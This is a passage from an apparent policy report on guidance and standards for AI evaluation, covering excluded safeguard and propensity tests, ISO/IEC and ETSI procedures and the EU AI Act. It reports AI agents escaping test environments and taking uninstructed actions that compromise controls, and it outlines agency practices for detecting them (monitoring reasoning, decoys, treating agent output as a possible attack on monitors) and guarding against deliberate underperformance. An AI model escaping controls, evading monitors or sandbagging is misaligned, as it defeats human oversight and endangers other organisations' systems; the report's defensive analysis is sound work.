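| Safeguard | Whether attackers can get around a model's protections | None |
| Propensity | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | None |
| Human uplift | How much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search | Suggestions from RAND, a research institute |

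Its stated reason for choosing automated capability tests was that new evaluators would probably run these first. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Network also excluded refusal tests, which evaluators can automate. Another likely reason is that the institutes could agree more easily on capability tests. Many capability questions have a correct answer that every institute can accept. For a refusal test, the institutes would have to agree on which requests a model should refuse. For many propensity tests, they would have to agree on which behaviour is undesirable. In the joint agent tests, annotators could not agree on whether an agent may send identifiable personal data to a doctor.

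Agentic tests require extra decisions about tools, simulated environments and the software around the model, and uplift studies need human participants. The Network could point to advice elsewhere on both, so excluding them is weaker evidence of disagreement than excluding safeguard and propensity tests. AISI says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

The choice left some of the most important safety questions without shared guidance. A capability test can show that a model is capable enough to help an attacker. The excluded tests examine whether the model's safeguards would stop the attacker, and whether the model would do harm without being asked.

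### Guidance after a summer of incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments, in some cases reaching other organisations' systems. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

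According to the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the agent's task or preserve human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but did not become one.

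"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent steals a file on its own initiative to complete a task, that is a control incident, but it is not primarily one if the agent was following a malicious instruction someone hid in a web page. Ordinary cybersecurity guidance treats the computer system as the target of an incident, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source.

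The practices follow five phases.

| Phase | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access they need, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor reasoning and actions, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve logs and model weights, shut down the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies and test the new controls before restarting |
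| Report | 8 to 10 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Much of this advice comes from cybersecurity. The agencies built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide, SP 800-61, and security teams would recognise the advice to limit access, protect logs and replace stolen credentials. Other advice is specific to AI. Operators should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. When a model develops unwanted behaviour during training, they should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

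This borrowing is one reason the agencies could publish within months. They had also started before the summer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May, traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its report on it in November. The agencies had already published the practices by then, but the report still listed a voluntary document on agent incidents as future work, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

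The route to publication was also shorter than for AI 800-2. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback came from members of a NIST consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. There was apparently no public comment period. NIST had planned the task group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate agents, so its members had relevant experience, but outsiders had less opportunity to object.

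In December, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argued in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) that the agencies had neglected organisations whose systems an agent enters. The agencies do ask developers to notify these organisations and share timelines and transcripts with them, but offer the organisations themselves little advice.

He also criticised the definition for excluding agents that follow an attacker's instructions, but existing cybersecurity guidance already applies to many such cases, so the gap is smaller than it looks. His point about monitoring is stronger, because the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but do not list the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. A security company may profit from a recommendation to monitor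 these, but participants in the May workshop had already called for better control of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### The case for revising before formalising

A publisher can revise guidance without a vote, which is useful when even basic recommendations are uncertain. In the earlier example of a 200-item benchmark with one run per item, the standard error was 3.2 points when generalising to similar items. The Network's rule of thumb leaves only 40 to 60 of those items for the final score, which raises the standard error to between 5.9 and 7.2 points. If evaluators find this loss of precision too great, the Network can change the proportions in its next edition. A committee that had put the same proportions in an international standard would have to draft a revision and hold another vote.

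Guidance also lets users try a practice before anyone requires it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a trial in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure worked through a simulated incident with a draft playbook. Participants in such an exercise can discover that a step is unclear, or that two organisations each expect the other to act first, but they cannot learn whether the playbook would limit the damage in a real incident.

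Another advantage of guidance is that it can present disagreements without resolving them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for developers to decide how much risk from a model is acceptable. They can compare the model with a fixed baseline, the situation at a chosen date. OpenAI, for instance, measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Developers can instead take a marginal approach and assess how much risk the model adds given what people can already obtain.

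A fixed baseline gives a stable limit but can hold back a careful developer while its competitors carry on. With a marginal approach, each new model may add only a little risk, but the total can keep growing. The Forum could set out both positions and leave the question open. A committee writing a requirement would have to choose one or use wording loose enough to allow both, which would only hide the disagreement.

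### Evidence of use, effect and revision

The Network is the clearest user of AI 800-2, since it adopted much of the NIST draft's structure. Wider use may follow. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's testing centre plans to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two plan to produce checklists for other agencies. Neither NIST nor the Network appears to have published figures on how many evaluators follow its guidance.

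Evidence that guidance has an effect is weaker still. AISI expects shared guidance to make evaluations more comparable, but no published study seems to test this. A fairly simple study could have several laboratories test the same model, half with the guidance and half without, and compare how much the scores vary within each group. When three institutes shared code and transcripts in 2024, their mathematics scores moved much closer together. Written advice might achieve less, because it cannot specify every detail that shared code does.

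Publishers show a few signs of revising their texts as they learn. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed which risks they cover in the second versions of their frameworks. After the May workshop, NIST decided to update SP 800-61 for AI. According to MeriTalk, the update might have one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans a standing group of practitioners to identify gaps.

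The effect of comments on AI 800-2 is harder to trace, because CAISI did not plan to publish them and no final text shows what changed. The Network's guidance gives a partial indication. NAAIMES refers readers interested in agents to the Princeton group's research paper, but still advises evaluators to balance the number of repeated runs against their budget, the approach the group had asked NIST to change four months earlier.

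Guidance can be revised, but revision may still be slow. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces NIST's incident guidance back to a 1991 publication. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 remained in force for more than twelve years. Guidance that goes that long without revision has little advantage over a standard, which its committee could also have revised in that time.

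### Neglect, self-interest and unfinished drafts

Organisations can ignore voluntary guidance, which is its most obvious weakness. According to METR, twenty companies had promised to publish a safety framework by December 2025, but only twelve had done so. Pressure from customers, insurers or courts can help. The National Law Review expects the October incident practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, even though the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. If that happens, a developer might follow them to reduce its legal risk. Without such pressure, the developers that most need the guidance may be the least likely to follow it.

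Guidance also tends to come from people with an interest in its content. Developers wrote the safety frameworks, and an association of developers surveyed them. The Princeton researchers recommended measures from their own work. Some of this is unavoidable, because the organisations that build and test advanced models know most about what goes wrong. Formal standards committees depend on many of the same experts. A publisher can limit the problem by inviting outside comments, publishing them and explaining which it accepted. NIST took the first of these steps for AI 800-2 and apparently none for the incident practices.

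Some guidance never gets beyond a draft. NIST AI 800-1 advises developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page listed the second public draft as open for comment until 15 March 2025. More than twenty months later, no final version seems to have appeared. The institute that wrote it became CAISI in June 2025, which may have interrupted the work, although NIST does not seem to have given a reason.

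The latest revision of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), went from draft to final version in exactly a year, so drafts do not always stall. By that measure, the AI 800-2 draft, ten months old at the end of November 2026, was not yet late, while AI 800-1 was well overdue.

A draft can influence other documents before it is finished. According to the Princeton University group, NIST cited AI 800-1 in its draft of AI 800-2, and the Network then built on AI 800-2. A weakness in either draft could therefore spread to later documents before NIST had responded to comments.

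## Formal standards: proposals, ballots and drafting time

To turn guidance into an international standard, someone has to propose it to a committee and take the text through several rounds of comments and votes. For AI, that committee is usually SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Only national standards bodies can vote, and some votes are open only to participating members, which are the bodies that have committed to working on the committee's projects.

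Rossi (2026) announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that ISO and IEC would use a single set of rules from 5 October 2026, with one time limit for all projects instead of several development tracks. ISO/IEC (2026) divide the work into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a subject that may not be mature enough | A formal proposal | 24 months |
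| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of those voting, and enough experts to do the work | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus among participating members | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
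| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same as for enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | None | 6 weeks |

### From proposal to published standard

A proposer, such as a national body, should supply a first draft or at least an outline. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, and at least four of the members in favour must nominate experts, or five if the committee has more than 16 participating members. The nomination requirement makes it harder to approve a project that nobody is willing to write.

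The working group's draft then goes to the wider committee for comments, and the committee has to respond to all of them. The committee may need several drafts before the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important stakeholder group still opposes the text on a substantial issue, and that the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting views. It does not require unanimity. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

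A draft can fail at the enquiry stage even with a clear majority in favour. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 22 for and 8 against. The 73 per cent in favour satisfies the two-thirds rule, but the 27 per cent against exceeds the limit of a quarter. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 20 per cent and the draft passes. Negative votes count only if they come with technical comments. If one of the eight opponents had given none, the draft would have passed without the ten extra votes, with 7 of 29 votes, or 24 per cent, against.

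A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee normally prepares a final text for a second vote, after which it can no longer make technical changes.

The default periods for voting and comments add up to only 38 weeks. Drafting and resolving comments take up most of the remaining time. A project has 36 months from entering the work programme to reach the approval stage, and it must reach the enquiry stage six months before that deadline. Projects that miss either date lapse automatically, although a standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months. With a 12-week proposal ballot and the full time allowed for the last steps, a standard can take about three years and eight months. Adding a preliminary stage and an extension can bring the total to more than six and a half years.

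The rules allow some time for pre-standardisation research. A committee can use the preliminary stage to study an emerging technology without setting target dates. It can also put a project on hold while laboratories compare results, and the pause does not count towards the 36 months. The rules do not require such a pause, but a committee writing a test for language models could use one to have several laboratories run the test on the same model, as the Network's members did, and learn how far the results differ before anyone votes.

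Each published standard has a stability date, and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. According to Rossi, these dates will replace ISO's periodic reviews from May 2027. A first edition's date can be up to five years after publication. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. It can confirm a standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time. A standard published in 2027 and confirmed in 2032 could therefore remain unchanged until 2044.

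A committee can also start a revision at any time, even while the first edition is still at the enquiry stage. If material changes too often for repeated ballots, ISO/IEC can have a maintenance agency update the document or publish the standard as a database. Either might suit a catalogue of known attacks on AI models better than a full revision every few years.

### Technical specifications and PAS documents

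A committee that is not ready for a full standard can choose a quicker document with a lower voting threshold.

| | International standard | Technical specification | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to start | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Two-thirds | Simple majority; for an outside document, the chair can start the ballot |
| Vote on the text | 12 weeks, usually followed by 6 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
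| Vote to publish | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Two-thirds of participating members | Simple majority of participating members |
| First stability date | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 6 years |
| Maximum lifetime | None | None | 6 years, then conversion or withdrawal |

If 30 participating members vote, a technical specification needs 20 votes and a PAS needs 16, so a text with 18 votes could become a PAS but not a technical specification. A committee can also publish a technical specification after a draft standard has failed its vote, so readers cannot tell from the label "technical specification" alone whether the subject was immature or the members disagreed.

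A technical specification is provisional but has no expiry date, so a committee can keep confirming it for decades. With a publicly available specification (PAS), the committee must make a decision within six years. That deadline is an advantage for a fast-changing AI practice, and road-vehicle engineers have used PAS documents in this way, but a PAS may have the support of barely half the committee.

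ISO/IEC also allow competing technical specifications and PAS documents, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard. Two methods for testing the same property could therefore coexist while laboratories find out which works better.

The ISO and IEC experts have so far chosen to write technical specifications for AI testing. Under the new rules, the unfinished specification on text-generating systems could go directly from a working-group draft to a single eight-week ballot. The committee could also circulate it for comments first, which would take longer but give national bodies a chance to correct mistakes before voting.

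### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's zero drafts are meant to shorten drafting by giving a committee a detailed text to start from. NIST opened the project's web page on 4 March 2025 and offered four possible topics. After public input, it chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. It set aside the other two, which were terminology for the parts of an AI system and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST looked for topics with a scientific basis and tried to avoid overlap with existing standards projects.

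The testing draft has reached only the outline stage. NIST's *Outline* (2025) was open for comments until 12 September 2025. It proposes a general framework that separates four activities. Evaluation, the broadest, covers any documented judgement of whether a system meets set criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it suits a particular use. A supplier could verify that a chatbot answers in every language listed in the contract, but a hospital would have to validate that the chatbot suits its patients.

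NIST does not plan to prescribe test methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point", but it intends to summarise current methods in an appendix. It expects many findings about AI systems to be probabilistic, because evaluators usually cannot break a large model into parts and check each one, as they would with ordinary software. The resulting standard would give evaluators common terms and a way to choose methods, but would not specify how to score a model.

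NIST is to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, NIST will have no more influence over the text than any other contributor. If, for example, NIST submitted the draft in January 2027 and INCITS/AI forwarded it immediately, the proposal ballot could close in April 2027, and the project would have until April 2030 to reach the approval stage.

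The documentation draft is further along. NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) on 30 July 2026, almost 17 months after the project began. It lists the fields that public documentation of a model or dataset should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) calls it the pilot's first draft and says the templates could help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own.

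Comments closed on 16 September, after which NIST planned to revise the text, possibly for the last time, and submit it to a standards body. Later comments may still influence NIST's contributions to the formal standard. At the end of July, the project had produced one public draft and one outline, and had submitted neither topic to a standards body.

There is therefore no evidence yet that the pilot has saved time. A zero draft can shorten the drafting stages, but not the ballots. Suppose it takes 20 months to prepare and saves the committee 12 months of drafting. If the committee would otherwise have started when work on the zero draft began, the formal project would be a year shorter, but the standard would be published eight months later. Later drafts may be quicker, since NIST had to work out the process during the pilot. Dunietz also gives wider participation as a goal, and the pilot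 could achieve that without saving time. To measure the effect on speed, NIST could compare projects based on zero drafts with similar SC 42 projects, counting from the first outline to the published standard.

### From a UK code to a European Standard

Cybersecurity for AI has already gone from guidance to a formal standard. The UK government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations the EU recognises, based the standard on it.

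| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice | January 2025 | Voluntary guidance from the UK government |
| TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Technical specification, 15 pages |
| Draft EN 304 223 | September 2025 | Draft for public enquiry and vote, 16 pages |
| EN 304 223 | Adopted 8 December 2025 | European Standard, 16 pages |

ETSI's committee on securing AI completed the technical specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) on 15 April. It contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed "trackable principles", according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. The committee then put a new version through a combined public enquiry and vote. National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries gathered comments from industry, governments and universities, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

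The main change was in the document's status. The technical specification and the European Standard both have 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the disposal of data and models. The September draft and the final version have the same principle headings, although individual provisions may have changed. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, according to the front matter of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard.

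The sequence took less than a year, partly because much of the work was already done. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published guidelines in 2023, and ETSI reports that the guidelines and the code drew comments from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in over 20 countries. This case is therefore a poor guide to how long a committee would need if it started without an agreed text. European bodies, for instance, are late with the standards they are writing for the AI Act.

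The subject also helped, because security engineers already had decades of experience with protecting infrastructure, checking suppliers and installing updates, and could apply much of it to AI. ETSI (2026) describes the standard as a combination of established practice and new measures for threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. An auditor can check many of these practices from records. For example, an auditor can check whether a company has an inventory of its models and datasets, and the result does not depend on how anyone prompts the model.

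Requirements for controlling a model's behaviour are harder to write because experts have not agreed on which behaviour is unacceptable or how to test for it. ETSI's closest headings are "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation" and "Monitor the system's behaviour". The word "appropriate" lets the committee require testing without deciding which tests are good enough.

More detailed advice is in separate documents, including an implementation guide and a specification for assessing conformity. A planned report will apply the principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and misinformation. Keeping this material separate lets ETSI update the examples without another vote on the standard.

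The European Standard's reference list shows how quickly such a text can become outdated. It includes OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI had replaced several months before the standard was adopted. The reference is only informative, so no requirement depends on it. If the committee had copied one of the framework's risk thresholds into a requirement, the standard would have needed a revision to stay current. ETSI expects the standard to reduce compliance costs and improve interoperability, but gives no figures for either.

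### Safety frameworks and existing risk standards

Standards on model behaviour could draw on developers' safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The comparison also includes product safety guidance and a medical device standard.

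| Task | Safety frameworks | Risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Name an officer or group, but say little about resources | Make top management accountable, separate oversight from management and call for enough resources |
| Set limits | Use capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification | Base criteria on consequences and likelihood |
| Identify risks | Start from a short list, such as weapons and cyberattacks | Search broadly for causes, events and gaps in knowledge |
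| Analyse risks | Rely mainly on model evaluations | Combine several techniques and estimate the level of risk |
| Decide | Link results to options such as releasing a model or stopping its development | Compare results with the criteria and record the decision |
| Reduce risks | List safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | Call for a justified plan and a check on the risk that remains |

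The standards have a clearer structure but lack several practices that developers already use. The general risk standards do not explicitly cover channels for reporting serious AI incidents. Risk standards rarely include outside testing of models or early warning signs that trigger deeper evaluation. They are also abstract, and committees update them too slowly for frontier AI.

A more basic mismatch is that risk standards usually begin with a product's purpose and where people will use it, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers could start with uses inside their own companies, where the setting is known, and learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring after release.

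Most AI safety frameworks also define thresholds by capability rather than risk. They describe in words what a model must not be able to do, without estimating how likely harm would be. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Without such estimates, thresholds are hard to compare. Suppose one "high" threshold corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and another "high" threshold to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a million. The expected number of deaths per year is one for the first threshold and 100 for the second.

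The memo recommends combining the two kinds of document. Future standards for frontier AI should require developers to justify their thresholds, connect them to severity and likelihood, and assess risk before and after applying safeguards. They should also specify when a developer must consult outside experts and how staff can report problems safely.

Most of these recommendations concern process. A committee could require a developer to explain its threshold even if the committee doesn't know what the right threshold is. That makes the proposals easier to adopt soon, but a developer could comply by carefully documenting a threshold that is far too high. Estimating likelihood would be more informative, but estimates for catastrophes that have never happened may be little better than guesses.

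The comparison is limited because Ziosi and colleagues worked from published policies, and they acknowledge that developers may do more internally than they disclose.

### Membership, cost and private evidence

Experts join a working group through a national body or a liaison organisation. To become a liaison organisation, a group must be not-for-profit, with relevant expertise and its own process for reaching consensus. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must then accept it. Companies do not qualify, but their staff can take part through their national body or a trade association. Liaison organisations cannot vote, though some can propose projects, and ISO/IEC require committees to treat their comments like those of national bodies.

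Time is probably the largest burden of taking part. An expert who spends one day a week on a project for 36 months gives it about 150 working days, usually at an employer's expense. A large developer can afford this more easily than a university laboratory or a charity. The resulting text is likely to reflect the practices of organisations that can pay for regular attendance, even if nobody intends to exclude the others.

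The rules on consensus can reinforce this. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if it comes from "an important part of the concerned interest", and the committee's leaders decide what that means in each case. They can record a lone researcher's objection and carry on. Even sustained opposition is not a veto, although objectors can appeal. Without a rule like this, a single participant could block every standard, but the rule puts people with few allies at a disadvantage.

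Developers also have the advantage of knowing more than other committee members. They rarely publish their threat models, and often describe red teaming and other methods only in general terms. A committee writing a requirement on safeguards may therefore depend on the developers' own experts to tell it what works. It can accept their account, ask for evidence that they may be unwilling to share, or settle for a general requirement to document and justify decisions. Confidentiality is sometimes reasonable, but it leaves other members unable to check the experts' claims.

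Open consultation can partly correct the imbalance. Anyone can email comments on a zero draft, and organisations can hold listening sessions and pass on the results. A researcher with one useful finding can contribute it in an afternoon. Comments are also more useful at this stage than later, because the structure of the text can still change. But commenters have no vote, and a committee may later remove what they persuaded NIST to include.

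Consultation does little to give a standards committee access to evidence that developers keep private. A government institute could test models and safeguards in confidence and give the committee combined results. Members would have to trust the institute's methods, but would depend less on what developers chose to tell them.

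## How laws give guidance and standards force

A voluntary document can acquire legal weight in several ways. The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, and to a code of practice for general-purpose models until harmonised standards for them exist. US state laws on frontier AI refer more loosely to standards and best practice. Courts may also use guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

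### Presumption of conformity

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or police use in law enforcement. A system must be accurate and robust, for instance, but the Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Under Article 40, a standard acquires legal effect in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it.
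2. A committee drafts the text, and national members comment and vote.
3. The standards bodies publish it.
4. The Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law.
5. The Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the fourth step as a review of the standard's substance, so the Commission can decline to cite a standard that a committee has properly approved.

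Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). A standard on logging therefore creates no presumption about accuracy. A company can also ignore the standard and show compliance another way.

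A harmonised standard can also spare a company an outside assessment. Under Article 43, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the provider of a biometric system such as face recognition may do its own assessment if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent assessor designated under the Act, must normally assess the system. Providers of hiring software and most other listed high-risk systems do their own assessments whether or not a standard exists, so a standard mainly offers them legal certainty.

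Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only when standards or equivalent EU specifications cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. One missing standard can therefore make outside assessment compulsory.

EN 18286, a standard on quality management, had completed the first three steps by 30 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act. That description was legally premature, because the Commission starts its review only after publication.

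Another doubt about EN 18286 is that, on a literal reading of Article 40, it might give no presumption of conformity even after citation. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is a provider obligation in Section 3. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, suggests that the presumption extends to Section 3, because it amends Article 40 to mention a presumption of conformity with both sections. However, it leaves the sentence that creates the presumption unchanged.

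### Common specifications

If the standards bodies do not deliver, the European Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. Its *Article 41* page sets out two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that neglects fundamental rights or does not match the request. Second, the Commission must have cited no suitable standard in the Official Journal and expect to cite none within a reasonable period.

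The Commission must consult an advisory forum and submit the specifications to a committee of member states. Once adopted, they give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

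This works when a committee refuses to act or cannot agree. It helps less when nobody knows how to measure a property, because the Commission would rely on the same research and many of the same experts as the committee.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. The chapter's obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, among other things, and Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. No formal standard for testing language models existed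 when this duty took effect.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is serving in place of a harmonised standard for now. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Developers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. Article 53 has a similar arrangement.

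Legislators set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. Under *Article 56*, the Commission could impose common rules if the Code was unfinished by 2 August or inadequate. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025), about ten weeks late but in time to avoid those rules. The Omnibus later removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

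| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares it | European standards bodies | The Commission | Working groups chaired by independent experts |
| What gives it legal weight | Citation in the Official Journal | A formal legal act | The Commission's assessment |
| Effect for a company that follows it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | The company may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
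| What a company must do otherwise | Show compliance another way | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent | Show other adequate means of compliance |

The Omnibus states in its recitals that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but the Commission does not have to assume so. This might matter little for a developer that has carefully followed the whole Code, but it would matter more in a dispute over whether a developer's evaluation was good enough.

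The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must make their evaluations valid and reproducible, elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

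The chapter repeatedly refers to the state of the art instead of prescribing particular tests. The Code's requirements can therefore rise as methods improve, without anyone revising the text, and guidance from the Network or NIST could become evidence of what the state of the art is. The drawback is that developers cannot be sure what this requires, such as which of the three institutes' prompts to use for the SQuAD2.0 reading test.

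No replacement for the Code appears to be close. The Commission's request for AI Act standards concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so the interim arrangement could last for years.

### References to best practice

Legislators can also refer to good practice without naming a document or waiting for a standard. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They must then comply with the framework.

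Developers have a duty to explain, but not to adopt any particular standard. Suppose one developer writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, while another writes that it reviewed the standard and found it unsuitable for frontier models. Both have arguably given the required explanation, but only the first has made a commitment that the state could enforce, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

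The law does not settle when an industry has reached consensus. Deployment safeguards are a fairly clear case of consensus, since they appear in all twelve frameworks METR compared. Full elicitation appears in only seven, so a regulator might call it an emerging practice, while a developer that leaves it out could reply that almost half the industry does the same. Surveys of developers' practices are usually a step towards guidance, but they could therefore also become legal evidence.

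New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, offered a stronger incentive. Early versions would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence against some injury claims. A poor certification test could therefore have protected a developer from claims by people its system had harmed.

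The EU's Omnibus uses the same technique. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that can foreseeably generate intimate images of identifiable people without consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such images. Possible measures include removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A provider therefore has to keep up with research on safeguards, even though no harmonised standard specifies which ones to use.

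Guidance can gain legal weight even when no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. A lawyer can present published guidance as evidence of what that care involves. Lawyers expect both NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and the October 2026 practices on agent incidents to serve as benchmarks for such care.

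A company can be negligent even if it follows common practice in its industry. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be negligent for omitting a cheap and effective safeguard that no guidance yet recommends.

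Some legislatures offer more certainty. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives businesses a defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law rewards companies for adopting guidance, but it works well only if the guidance is sound and its publisher keeps it up to date.

### The delay to the European standards

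In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects by April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, took on the work but missed the deadline. In 2025, the Commission renewed the request with a new deadline of August 2026. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start that month, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if they had arrived on time.

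By October 2025, the standards bodies expected to miss the second date too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures intended to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments, and each draft would go to public enquiry, where national members and others could respond. If the result was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote.

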